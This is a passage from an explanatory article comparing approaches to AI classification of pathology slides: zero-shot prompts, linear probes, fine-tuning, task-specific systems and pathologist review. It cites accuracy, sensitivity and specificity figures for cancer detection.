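|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompts | None in principle | Pathologist to word the classes | CAMELYON16 slides: AUC of 0.46 to 0.62 across nine models |
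| Linear probe on a tissue encoder | About 20 patches for a first version | Pathologist, and someone who can write a little code | PCam: 88.5% with UNI-2 |
| Prompt tuning or fine-tuning | 16 images per class, up to many thousands | Machine-learning engineer | Tuned PLIP on tissue: 85.4%, but 52.8% on other datasets |
| Task-specific supervised system | Hundreds of slides or more, often with outlined tumours | Vendor or research team | CAMELYON16 slides: AUC of 0.994 |
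| Pathologist's review | None | Trained pathologist | CAMELYON16 slides: AUC of 0.966 without a time limit, 0.810 with one |

Zero-shot prompts make most sense where a mistake does little harm, such as searching an archive for slides of a certain type or sorting images before a pathologist labels them. They can also work well on slides with a lot of tumour, as CONCH's prompts did on common types of lung and kidney cancer.

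One labelled image per class can work about as well as prompts, however. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared prompts with labelled images on nine medical tasks, using CONCH for tissue and similar specialised models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Prompts averaged 50.2%. A classifier that ignored the text and picked the class with the most similar average image got 50.1% with one labelled image per class, 61.3% with four and 67.4% with 16. I'd therefore use prompts only until someone has labelled a few dozen images.

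A probe is the easiest next step, but it only classifies patches, and classifying a whole slide also requires a rule for combining the patch results. Prompt tuning and fine-tuning can fit a task more closely, but the resulting model may work only on data like its training set. I see little reason to prefer them to a probe on a strong tissue encoder when labels are scarce.

Task-specific systems have the best evidence for detecting metastases. Cheng and Wong (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology*, describe one for colorectal cancer that had a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 96.7% in one group of patients and 100% for both in another. They also warn that such systems often lose accuracy on slides from other institutions because the stains and scanners differ.

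Such systems differ most in specificity. Cheng and Wong describe another system, for lymph nodes in breast cancer, that had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 41.5%. Of the cases it flagged, 29.5% were cancer, which means about 20 in every 100 cases contained cancer. The system would flag all 20 along with about 47 healthy ones, and correctly clear the other 33. A pathologist would still have to look at two-thirds of the cases, but could probably dismiss many of the false alarms quickly, since they came from things like crushed lymphocytes that reviewers recognised easily.

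These systems do not have to replace the pathologist to be useful. Cheng and Wong cite work in which AI assistance raised detection of micro-metastases from 81.9% to 95.8% and of isolated tumour cells from 68.0% to 96.2%, while cutting review time by 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their review that prospective studies, which follow new patients through real laboratory work, are still needed to show such a benefit for pathology foundation models.
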